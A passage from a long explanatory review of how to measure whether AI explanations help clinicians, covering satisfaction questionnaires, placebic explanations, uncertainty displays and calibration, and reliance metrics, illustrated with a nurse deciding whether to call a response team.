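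Users again rate statements from 1 to 5, but there are ten of them, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.20, and a user who is neutral about everything gives 0.60, which is easy to mistake for mild approval. In one example, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital gave the Framingham Risk Tool, a long-established calculator for heart disease risk, ratings that added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The paper contains no validation study, although its authors were planning one. They also admit that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "neutral" to "agree", which makes adding up the ratings questionable.

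In several statements, users rate practical matters that Hoffman's scale leaves out: whether the explanation arrived in time, whether they could change the level of detail, whether they needed help to understand it, and whether explanations were consistent with each other. But no statement concerns the AI's accuracy. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that the scale mixes the goodness of the explanation with the user's satisfaction.

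The statement that gives the scale its name is a problem. Users rate whether the explanations helped them to understand causality, but most machine-learning models work from correlations, as Holzinger and colleagues themselves note. A high score on this item may therefore reflect a misunderstanding. If the nurse gives her chart a 5 because she now believes the fast pulse is causing the danger, she has misread the chart.

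With only a few experts, the scale may work better as a way to start a conversation. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* had experts fill in an adapted version after each round of a task, then used their answers to ask detailed follow-up questions.

### What satisfaction ratings are good for

The usual argument for measuring satisfaction is that people won't adopt an aid they dislike. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, warn that patients and physicians might ignore or reject correct diagnoses that come without explanations. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, offers some support from a study in which 275 Spanish health professionals rated 16 written scenarios about clinical AI. Explainability had a large effect on their trust (0.63), close behind a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement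 among the team (0.64). The AI's stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10.

The professionals were reacting to descriptions, and might behave differently with a real tool. If they behave the same way, trust would be a problematic standard, because an inaccurate tool with a familiar screen and an appealing explanation would score very well on it.

Adding an explanation doesn't guarantee adoption either. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes research by Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues, who gave British general practitioners (GPs) an algorithm's estimate of a patient's cancer risk. The GPs changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up study, a chart showing the weight of each factor did not increase GPs' trust in the algorithm or their uptake of its advice.

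Ratings can also help show whether people will read an explanation, provided researchers ask about particular situations. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation only if the AI's risk rating differed from their own impression. Such a clinician may rarely look at the explanation but still be glad to have it. Experience probably matters too, as a senior nurse whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. An average rating across the ward could hide the fact that new nurses depend on an explanation everyone else ignores.

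Timing also affects the ratings. In simulations by Alam and Mueller, with participants acting as patients, explanations improved satisfaction while the AI was revising its diagnosis but had little effect before or after. A hospital that surveys its nurses only at the end of a quiet month could miss how satisfied they were on the one night when the explanation mattered to them.

Users are the best judges of whether an explanation is cluttered. In one study that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, users rated whether an explanation was long and used more words than it needed. No performance test would measure this directly, and Hoffman's scale no longer includes a similar question. A hospital could easily add one and also ask nurses which lines they would delete.

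### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but contains no new information. On the ward, it might only repeat what the nurse already knows, such as "The score is 45% because the model combined his vital signs and laboratory results and found a raised risk."

In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier, sometimes giving the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. When the request was for five pages, 93% of people agreed if they heard this reason and 60% if they heard none. When it was for twenty pages, 24% agreed with or without the reason. People apparently paid attention to what the reason said once the favour was big enough. That is mildly encouraging for safety-critical work, where a lot is at stake, though a nurse handling her tenth alert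 of the night may still accept an explanation without considering what it says.

The studies of AI that Shymanski and colleagues summarise have mixed results. Malin Eiband's group found that placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones did in a system that recommended healthy choices. Another team found that placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often. But Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful and meaningless heatmaps had significantly different effects on users' confidence. And in a study by Bingjie Liu, placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human.

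Shymanski and colleagues tested whether satisfaction ratings could reveal when an explanation is empty. They recruited 189 Americans online, almost none of them experts in the subject, and had them choose the best ages for people to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each one. A third saw only the answers. Another third also read an empty, or placebic, explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest also read an actionable explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without help, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy.

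| Group (63 people each) | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had read actionable explanations made smaller errors in the test than people who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025). They also did better than people who had no explanation, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073). The abstract slightly overstates the results by reporting that the actionable group significantly outperformed both others on objective measures, which is true only for the bonuses. Placebic explanations were no better than no explanation.

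Participants then rated the AI on a seven-point scale, and the two explanation groups' ratings differed by at most half a point. Satisfaction with the AI was also almost unrelated to test error (a correlation of −0.07). A developer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the explanation that taught people something.

But two of the three statements behind that rating were about enjoyment, such as whether the participant enjoyed the AI agent, and neither is on Hoffman's scale. Participants also rated how much the explanations helped them understand the scenarios. Those ratings were higher in the actionable group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Specific questions about usefulness may therefore be better than questions about enjoyment, though this study is not enough to confirm that.

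Participants who were more satisfied with the practice session did tend to have lower error (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39). But they rated the practice after the test, where they had seen their error on every answer, so they may have liked the practice because they had just done well. Similarly, a run of correct alerts on a ward could make nurses think better of the explanations, regardless of their content.

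### Ratings and real decisions

The warning that researchers cite most often on this point comes from a 2020 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which compared two common ways of evaluating explanations with how well people actually made decisions. One was the proxy task, in which people predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision, and the other was asking people which explanations they trusted and preferred. Results on the proxy tasks did not predict results on real decision tasks. People's ratings did not predict their performance either, even when both came from the same task. The study is therefore evidence against treating either user satisfaction or a good score on a prediction test as proof that an explanation will improve decisions.

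Later studies mostly agree that users' ratings are an unreliable guide to whether an explanation helps them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. Only information about the AI's record on similar past cases improved their decisions, but they did not report understanding the system any better, so a developer who relied on their reports would have rejected it.

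Professionals' ratings may also be unreliable, although Shymanski and colleagues mention some evidence that they are more reliable than other users' ratings. In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 33 physicians rated a box drawn around the suspicious area plus a written report as the best kind of explanation, including for understandability and completeness. Across all the kinds of explanation in the study, 50% of the physicians trusted false diagnoses. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* covers a larger study led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The polished explanations gave people unwarranted confidence. This effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with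 clinical training.

### Physicians and patients want different explanations

A satisfaction score measures the preferences of only the people who gave it. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 news report, describes a study in which physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) judged AI explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which cover what caused a condition and how it works in the body, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

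One possible reason is that a counterfactual such as "If your blood pressure were lower, your risk would be 12%" sounds like advice, and patients may be less aware than physicians that it isn't. If so, patients were more satisfied partly because they read too much into the explanation. The proxies may also have felt differently from people who were ill. Either way, a hospital shouldn't use patients' ratings to choose what nurses see, or nurses' ratings to choose what patients see.

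### When a satisfaction score should count

A satisfaction score deserves some weight if it comes from the people who will use the aid, after they have used it on realistic cases at a realistic pace. The AI should have been wrong on some of those cases, and the users should know which, because otherwise they are rating an aid they have never seen fail. The researchers should publish the ratings for each survey statement as well as the total. They should also include people who gave up on the aid, because surveying only the remaining users will inflate the score.

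I would add a placebic explanation to any such study, if "I" were the hospital's safety officer, since it costs almost nothing to write.

If users rate the real explanation no higher than an empty one, their satisfaction is not evidence that its content is good. A high satisfaction score should not justify using an aid that makes decisions worse. Satisfaction scores are most useful for choosing between aids that support decisions equally well.

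Those who care most about adoption have a fair reply, which is that an excellent aid does nothing for patients if nobody uses it. Simple arithmetic supports them:

total benefit = share of alerts where nurses use the aid × improvement per use.

Suppose aid A leads to four more correct decisions per 100 uses, but nurses find it tedious and use it for only 20% of alerts. It then adds 0.8 correct decisions per 100 alerts. Aid B leads to only two more per 100 uses, but nurses like it and use it for 70% of alerts, so it adds 1.4 per 100 alerts and the hospital should choose it.

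The reply is weaker as a defence of questionnaires, because a hospital can record how often nurses use an aid without asking whether they like it. Clinicians also use many models that are hard for them to interpret, according to *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. The paper cites a survey in which about 66% of physicians were using some form of machine learning in late 2024.

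Satisfaction can also increase harm if nurses use a faulty aid more often because they like it. Suppose aid C is pleasant to read but causes one extra wrong decision per 100 uses. If nurses use it for 90% of alerts, it causes 0.9 extra wrong decisions per 100 alerts.

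## Does the user know when the AI may be wrong?

Uncertainty awareness is a user's ability to tell which of the AI's outputs may be wrong. It depends partly on what the tool shows the user about its chance of error. A nurse can like an explanation, and even understand the model behind it, without knowing which alerts to doubt.

### Chance, missing data and unfamiliar patients

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so more patient records won't reduce it, but a different measurement might. For example, a scan could separate the men who are bleeding from those who aren't. A well-founded 45% is therefore a good reason to order a test, but not to distrust the tool. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, which more records could fill.

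A tool is most dangerous when it has no relevant data and the screen doesn't show this. Suppose a hospital tries a tool trained only on data from adults in its children's ward. A healthy two-year-old may have a pulse of 120 and take 30 breaths a minute, which would be alarming in an adult, so the tool might report a 95% risk. Epistemic uncertainty is very high here, but most models apply the same formula to every patient, including those unlike any in the training data. If the formula adds to the risk for each extra ten heartbeats a minute, patients whose heart rates are furthest from those in the training data get the most extreme scores.

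A separate check can catch some of these cases. The software measures how far a patient's readings are from those of the most similar patients in the training data, and shows a warning if the distance is unusually large. But it can only compare what is in the record, so the dialysis patient whom Adam Hart refused to give fluids might not have triggered a warning if the tool had no input for kidney failure.

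### How the displays work

The most common display is a confidence score, the probability that the model gives to its own answer. If a tool puts the risk of deterioration at 45% and so answers "stable", its confidence is 55%. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) explains how the calculation depends on the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averages the trees' probabilities. A neural network usually converts the outputs of its last layer into numbers that add up to 1. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a neural network many times on the same patient's data and switches off a random selection of its units each time. It treats large differences between the runs as a sign of uncertainty.

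A range shows how much the score could vary. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, made 100 copies of each case, added a little random noise to each copy, and calculated a 95% interval from the model's outputs. A range of 25% to 65% would show the nurse that small measurement errors could change the answer. A narrow range can still be wrong, because if the model scores a two-year-old wrongly, 100 near-copies of that child would all get the same wrong score. The researchers checked their ranges against the true answers before showing them to anyone, and wrote that using the method without this check would be "reckless and naive". The nurse can't make that check when deciding what to do, because the true answer isn't known yet.

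A prediction set lists every answer that remains plausible at a chosen error rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. Take a tool that divides its probability among the possible causes of a patient's decline. The hospital runs it on 99 past patients who were not in the training data and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. For each patient, it calculates

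misfit = 1 − probability the tool gave to the true diagnosis.

If the hospital wants its sets to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, it sorts the misfits from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th misfit is 0.70, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%. If the tool gives sepsis 50%, internal bleeding 35% and a blood clot in the lung 15%, the nurse sees "sepsis or internal bleeding". If it gives sepsis 85%, she sees only "sepsis".

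On average, at least 90% of such sets will contain the true diagnosis, however bad the model is, as long as new patients come from the same population as the 99. A bad model produces longer sets. But the guarantee is for patients as a whole, so the sets could be right 99% of the time after common operations and only 50% of the time after rare ones. In the Yale data, sets that always contained only "stable" would have met the 90% target and missed every patient in danger. The hospital can avoid this by calculating separate cut-offs for patients who deteriorated and patients who didn't.

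The tool can also display its accuracy on similar past cases. Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict where their AI went wrong. The tree sorted cases into groups, and the display gave the AI's accuracy for each group, such as 82.5%. The tree's own predictions were only 66% accurate. Figures from small groups are also imprecise. If the AI was right for 33 of 40 similar patients, or 82.5%, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. A hospital should also count only patients from outside the training data, since the AI in this study was right for 90% of its training cases and 80% of new ones.

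### When 90% means 75%

All these displays can be wrong. Suppose the tool labels 100 patients "stable" with 90% confidence each, but only 75 stay stable. The tool is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A nurse who believes the score expects 10 of the 100 patients to deteriorate, but 25 do.

That is enough to reverse her decision. If a missed deterioration is four times as bad as an unneeded call, she should call whenever the risk is above 20%. She thinks the risk is 10%, so she waits. It is really 25%, so she should have called. Here are the costs over all 100 patients, with one unneeded call counting as 1:

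| Choice | Cost she expects | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait every time | 40 | 100 |
| Call every time | 90 | 75 |

To measure calibration, a hospital can group cases by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct).

If the tool scored another 100 cases at 60% and got 60 right, the error would be ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075. The hospital could then correct the display to show 75% when the tool's score is 90%.

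Even a perfectly calibrated tool may not show the nurse which answers to doubt. For example, a tool that is right for 75% of patients could display "75%" beside every answer. She also needs discrimination, which researchers often measure with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC can also directly test the nurse's uncertainty awareness if she estimates how likely the tool is to be right on each of, say, 40 cases.

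### Why explanations rarely show doubt

Most explanation aids show why the AI gave its answer, but not how likely the answer is to be right. *Understanding Uncertainties In Explainable AI* describes explainable AI methods as revealing a model's internal logic. Schiller, in *Explaining Uncertainty*, treats confidence estimation as a separate field, uncertainty quantification.

A chart of feature contributions only divides the score into parts. Two men with scores of 45% could have identical charts even if one score is based on 2,000 similar patients and the other on six. A counterfactual gives slightly more of a hint that the AI may be wrong, because an answer that a tiny change in the inputs would reverse is probably unreliable.

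In principle, users can get some idea of a model's confidence from a contribution chart, because confidence is low when the factors for and against an answer nearly cancel out. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, suspect that people without training instead look at whether the top factors make sense. In their study, which involved predicting incomes, marital status was often the top factor whether the model's confidence was high or low, and it always looked sensible.

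### Confidence scores against explanations

Zhang and colleagues were among the first to test the two kinds of aid against each other. They asked 72 people online to predict whether Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000, from eight facts such as age and occupation. After each of 40 predictions, participants could keep their own answer or use the AI's. Half saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

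People who saw the AI's confidence score used its answer more often when the score was above 80%. People who did not see the score used the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore helped people judge when to trust the AI, but they did not make final answers more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, so when they doubted its answer, they had no better one to give. Some participants knew the person's marital status when the AI did not, but this made no clear difference.

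In a second experiment, nine people saw SHAP charts instead of confidence scores. They used the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, and their accuracy didn't improve. The sample is too small to show that explanations don't help, but the result raises doubts about the common assumption that they do.

*Why not both?* (2025) describes a larger experiment on the same kind of task. The paper lists 112 participants in the methods section but 120 in the abstract. Each participant judged whether each of 16 people earned more than $100,000, first alone and then with the AI, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers chose cases that covered every combination of high and low human confidence with high and low AI confidence.

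| Shown with the AI's answer | Clearly beat the AI's 75%? | Clearly beat their own first answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| Confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence and success rate for each income class | Yes | No |
| All of this and SHAP charts | Yes | No |

The last two groups started out more accurate, which left them less room to improve. In three of the four groups, accuracy rose significantly when the participant was unsure and the AI was confident. When both were confident, the group with SHAP charts became slightly but significantly less accurate.

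The charts taught people how the AI worked. When participants had to name the most influential factor for a particular person, 64.3% of the group with charts answered correctly and nobody else did. But the groups did equally well at judging whether the AI had made a mistake. Only two questions tested this, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

Showing the success rates strongly affected behaviour. When participants were unsure and the AI was confident, those who saw the rates switched to the AI's answer 89% of the time if it predicted a low income and 41% of the time if it predicted a high one. Those who saw only the AI's confidence switched 60% and 57% of the time. The paper discusses these rates as if they were the share of the AI's predictions that were right, but defines them as recall, the share of people in each income class whom the AI classified correctly. A nurse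 deciding whether to believe an alert from a ward tool needs to know what share of its alerts are right, which can be under half even if the tool flags 90% of the patients who deteriorate.

Schauer and Schnurr (2025), in *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*, found a stronger case for combining explanations with certainty scores. Participants rated the credit of fictional loan applicants as poor, standard or good, with help from an AI that was right about 71% of the time. One group saw only the AI's recommendations. The others also saw SHAP charts, certainty scores from Monte Carlo dropout, or both. Schauer and Schnurr planned for 150 people per group, each rating 36 cases in four phases: alone, with the AI, alone again, and finally with the option to let the AI decide.

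Only the combination significantly improved accuracy and trust, and it also had "positive spillover effects", according to the abstract. That doesn't prove the combination was better than certainty scores alone, because one group can reach significance and another just miss it even if they differ only slightly. Schauer and Schnurr also planned their sample around a significance level of 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. Still, their design allowed a test that *Why not both?* did not, because everyone who saw explanations in that experiment also saw the AI's confidence.

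### The AI's record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores*, by Nikolos Gurney, Ning Wang and colleagues, discusses the same 272-person experiment as *Beyond Predictions*. Participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, with help from an AI that was right about 32 of them. For four of the AI's eight errors, its confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both below 80%, which was a useful warning, but for the other four both were misleadingly high.

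The last two columns show the odds of following wrong advice relative to the odds for people who saw only the advice. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Participants saw | Correct decisions | Wrong advice, misleadingly high figure | Wrong advice, low figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
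| Advice and confidence | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, telling people that the AI was 80% accurate did not significantly improve their decisions. This is unsurprising, since the same number appeared for every case. Showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases did help, but so did showing them confidence scores, a result the paper's abstract leaves out.

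In Gurney and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed its confident errors more often than people who saw only its advice. They did so less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant. The same abstract nevertheless describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

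The main reason to show users a tool's record on similar patients is that it might alert them to errors the tool makes with high confidence. Behzad and colleagues could not test this because they chose only cases where the tool's confidence and its accuracy on similar patients were both above 80% or both below it. A better test would include patients for whom the tool is 95% confident but has been right for only half of similar patients.

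### Numbers, ranges and traffic lights

Marusich and colleagues had more success than Zhang and colleagues at improving decisions by showing people the AI's uncertainty. In their first experiment, 445 people judged incomes, credit risks or students' grades, and those who saw the AI's uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw only its predictions. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no meaningful difference whether the display showed a single value or a whole distribution, or whether it used a needle or dots.

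But simplifying the display too much can mislead people. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails from a list that an AI had ranked. Half saw decimal scores and half saw traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, the correct reply ranked second.

For one email, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and was shown with a yellow light, while the correct reply scored 0.24 and was shown with a red light. Of the people who saw decimals, 96% chose correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw lights. For the other email, the replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both were shown with yellow lights. Here 88% of the people who saw lights chose correctly, compared with only 66% of those who saw decimals. The red light probably discouraged people from choosing the correct reply, and the two yellow lights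 probably made them consider both replies. Two emails are very little evidence, and they may have differed in difficulty. But a hospital that turns risk scores into colours should check what happens to patients whose scores are just above or below each cut-off.

### What language models convey about their own confidence

A language model usually gives its answer in prose, and the reader has to guess from the wording how reliable the answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Then 301 people read the models' explanations, without these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

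The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the standard explanations did worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The explanations didn't convey the information about likely errors that the probabilities contained. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people may overestimate accuracy less on ordinary questions.

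Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. The extra text did not help people spot errors, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements. A hospital that uses long explanations for each alert may therefore make its nurses more confident in the model without helping them notice when it is wrong.

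Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it.

People also gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". A simple remedy may therefore be to match the phrase to the model's internal probability. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two happened to agree. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

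*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration matters even more when models work as agents, because they repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence or ask for help. An overconfident agent on a hospital ward might not request a blood test that would have shown it was wrong, and the nurse would see only its conclusion.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A nurse usually has more information because she can examine the patient, but she needs a warning that the AI may be wrong early enough to do so.

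## Does the user follow good advice and reject bad advice?

A nurse can think highly of an AI tool and still ignore its alerts when she is busy. Only her actions affect the patient, so researchers need to measure them separately from her opinion of the tool.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but decide that following the advice is still the best option, or trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation. Appropriate reliance also requires telling good advice from bad.

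Questionnaires only loosely predict how much people rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who reported relying on the AI more used its explanations more often and the underlying evidence less. A high rating may therefore come from someone who reads the explanation without checking the evidence.

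More trust is not always better. In an experiment by Schemmer's team, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its corrections but less likely to resist its mistakes.

### Eight possible outcomes

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers usually ask people to decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and ask for a final decision. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of labelling these combinations.

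| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
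| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the studies took the traditional view, which ignores the user's judgement before seeing the AI's advice. This view counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so it measures only how many decisions were correct. For example, a nurse who correctly calls the team is counted as relying on the AI appropriately, even if the nurse would have called without its advice.

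Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, which covers only the four rows where the person and the AI initially disagree. If they agree from the start and the person keeps the same answer, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

That view is sensible, but it leaves out some real harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 of their first diagnoses after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct ones to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, also reports doctors abandoning correct diagnoses that the AI had agreed with, and experts did so more often than non-experts. The doctors may have changed their minds only because they looked a second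 time, but a hospital would want to know about these changes either way.

Federico Cabitza's group proposed the dominance view, which only two studies used. It covers all eight rows and sorts them by whether the outcome was good or bad. Its vocabulary is confusing because its term for a nurse replacing a wrong answer with the AI's correct one is "beneficial overreliance", while most researchers use "overreliance" only for following wrong advice.

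### The measures

The two simplest measures ignore whether the AI was right:

agreement = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switching = changes to the AI's answer / cases of initial disagreement.

The next two take correctness into account:

overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice rejected / all right advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios count only cases where the advice could have changed the outcome:

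relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept / cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice.

The scores for following good advice and rejecting bad advice both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Schemmer and colleagues keep the two scores separate because an average would hide the difference between a nurse who follows every alert and one who ignores them all.

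Papers also use the same names for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis calculate overreliance and underreliance as shares of all initial disagreements, and they count a case as overreliance only if the person was initially right. Two papers could therefore report very different rates for the same nurse's decisions.

Measuring overreliance also requires a baseline without AI, or researchers may blame the AI for mistakes people would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In other consultations, the researchers generated suggestions but didn't show them to the physicians. When these hidden suggestions were wrong, physicians still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference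 could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### One explanation, 100 patients

Suppose a nurse decides whether to call the response team for each of 100 patients. Alone, she would be right about 70 of them, and the AI is right about 80:

- For 60 patients, both are right.
- For 20, she is wrong and the AI is right, so the AI could correct her.
- For 10, she is right and the AI is wrong, so the AI could mislead her.
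- For 10, both are wrong.

With the advice alone, she accepts 14 of the 20 possible corrections and resists 4 of the 10 misleading pieces of advice. When the hospital adds an explanation, she accepts 18 corrections but resists only 2 misleading pieces of advice. She never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her.

| Measure | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 78% | 80% |
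| Agreement | 90% | 96% |
| Switching | 67% | 87% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Overreliance, out of all wrong advice | 80% | 90% |
| Overreliance, out of all disagreements | 20% | 27% |
| Underreliance, out of all right advice | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Underreliance, out of all disagreements | 20% | 7% |

With the explanation, she gains four corrections and loses two decisions that she would have got right, for a net gain of two correct decisions. But she now accepts eight of the ten misleading pieces of advice instead of six. The explanation improved accuracy and cut underreliance by two-thirds but increased overreliance, so a developer and a critic could each support their case with true results.

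She also does no better than the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. As long as nothing changes in the cases where they agree, the pair beats the AI only if

relative self-reliance × misleading cases > (1 − relative AI reliance) × correctable cases.

The left side is the number of AI errors she stops, and the right side is the number of good corrections she rejects. With advice only, she stops 4 errors and rejects 6 corrections. With the explanation, she stops 2 and rejects 2. She would also have got 80 decisions right by following all the advice without reading the explanation.

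It's also doubtful that the explanation helped her tell good advice from bad. When she and the AI disagreed, she used to follow 70% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Now she follows 90% and 80%, so the gap is still 10 percentage points. A measure based on odds would show some improvement, but most of the change is that she follows the AI more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates losses caused by following the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart.

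### When the same explanation does harm

Whether this explanation is worth having depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the nurse. It raises one ratio by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2, so

change in correct decisions = 0.2 × correctable cases − 0.2 × misleading cases.

The number of correctable cases minus the number of misleading ones equals the number of patients the AI gets right minus the number the nurse gets right. An explanation with this effect therefore helps if the AI is more accurate than the nurse and does harm if the AI is less accurate.

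Suppose the hospital moves the tool to a ward where the AI is right for 70 patients and the nurses, unaided, are right for 80. There are now 10 correctable cases and 20 misleading ones. If nurses respond to the advice as before, they get 75 decisions right with the advice alone and 73 with the explanation as well, both fewer than the 80 they get right without the AI.

The relative harm of the errors can also change whether the explanation helps overall. In the original ward, suppose a missed deterioration is four times as harmful as an unneeded call. If the nurse wants to call in all 30 disagreements and the AI's output is "stable", the explanation prevents four unneeded calls but causes two more missed deteriorations, so it prevents 4 units of harm and adds 8. If she wants to wait in all 30 and the AI recommends calling, the explanation prevents four missed deteriorations and causes two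 unneeded calls, so it prevents 16 units of harm and adds 2.

A hospital should therefore calculate the two ratios separately for advice to call and advice to wait. An average over both could make an explanation look harmless even if it persuades nurses to wait when a patient is sick.

### What experiments find

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw the words that influenced it, highlighted using LIME. The AI classified 86% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews of which it classified only eight correctly.

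| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.30 | 0.39 |
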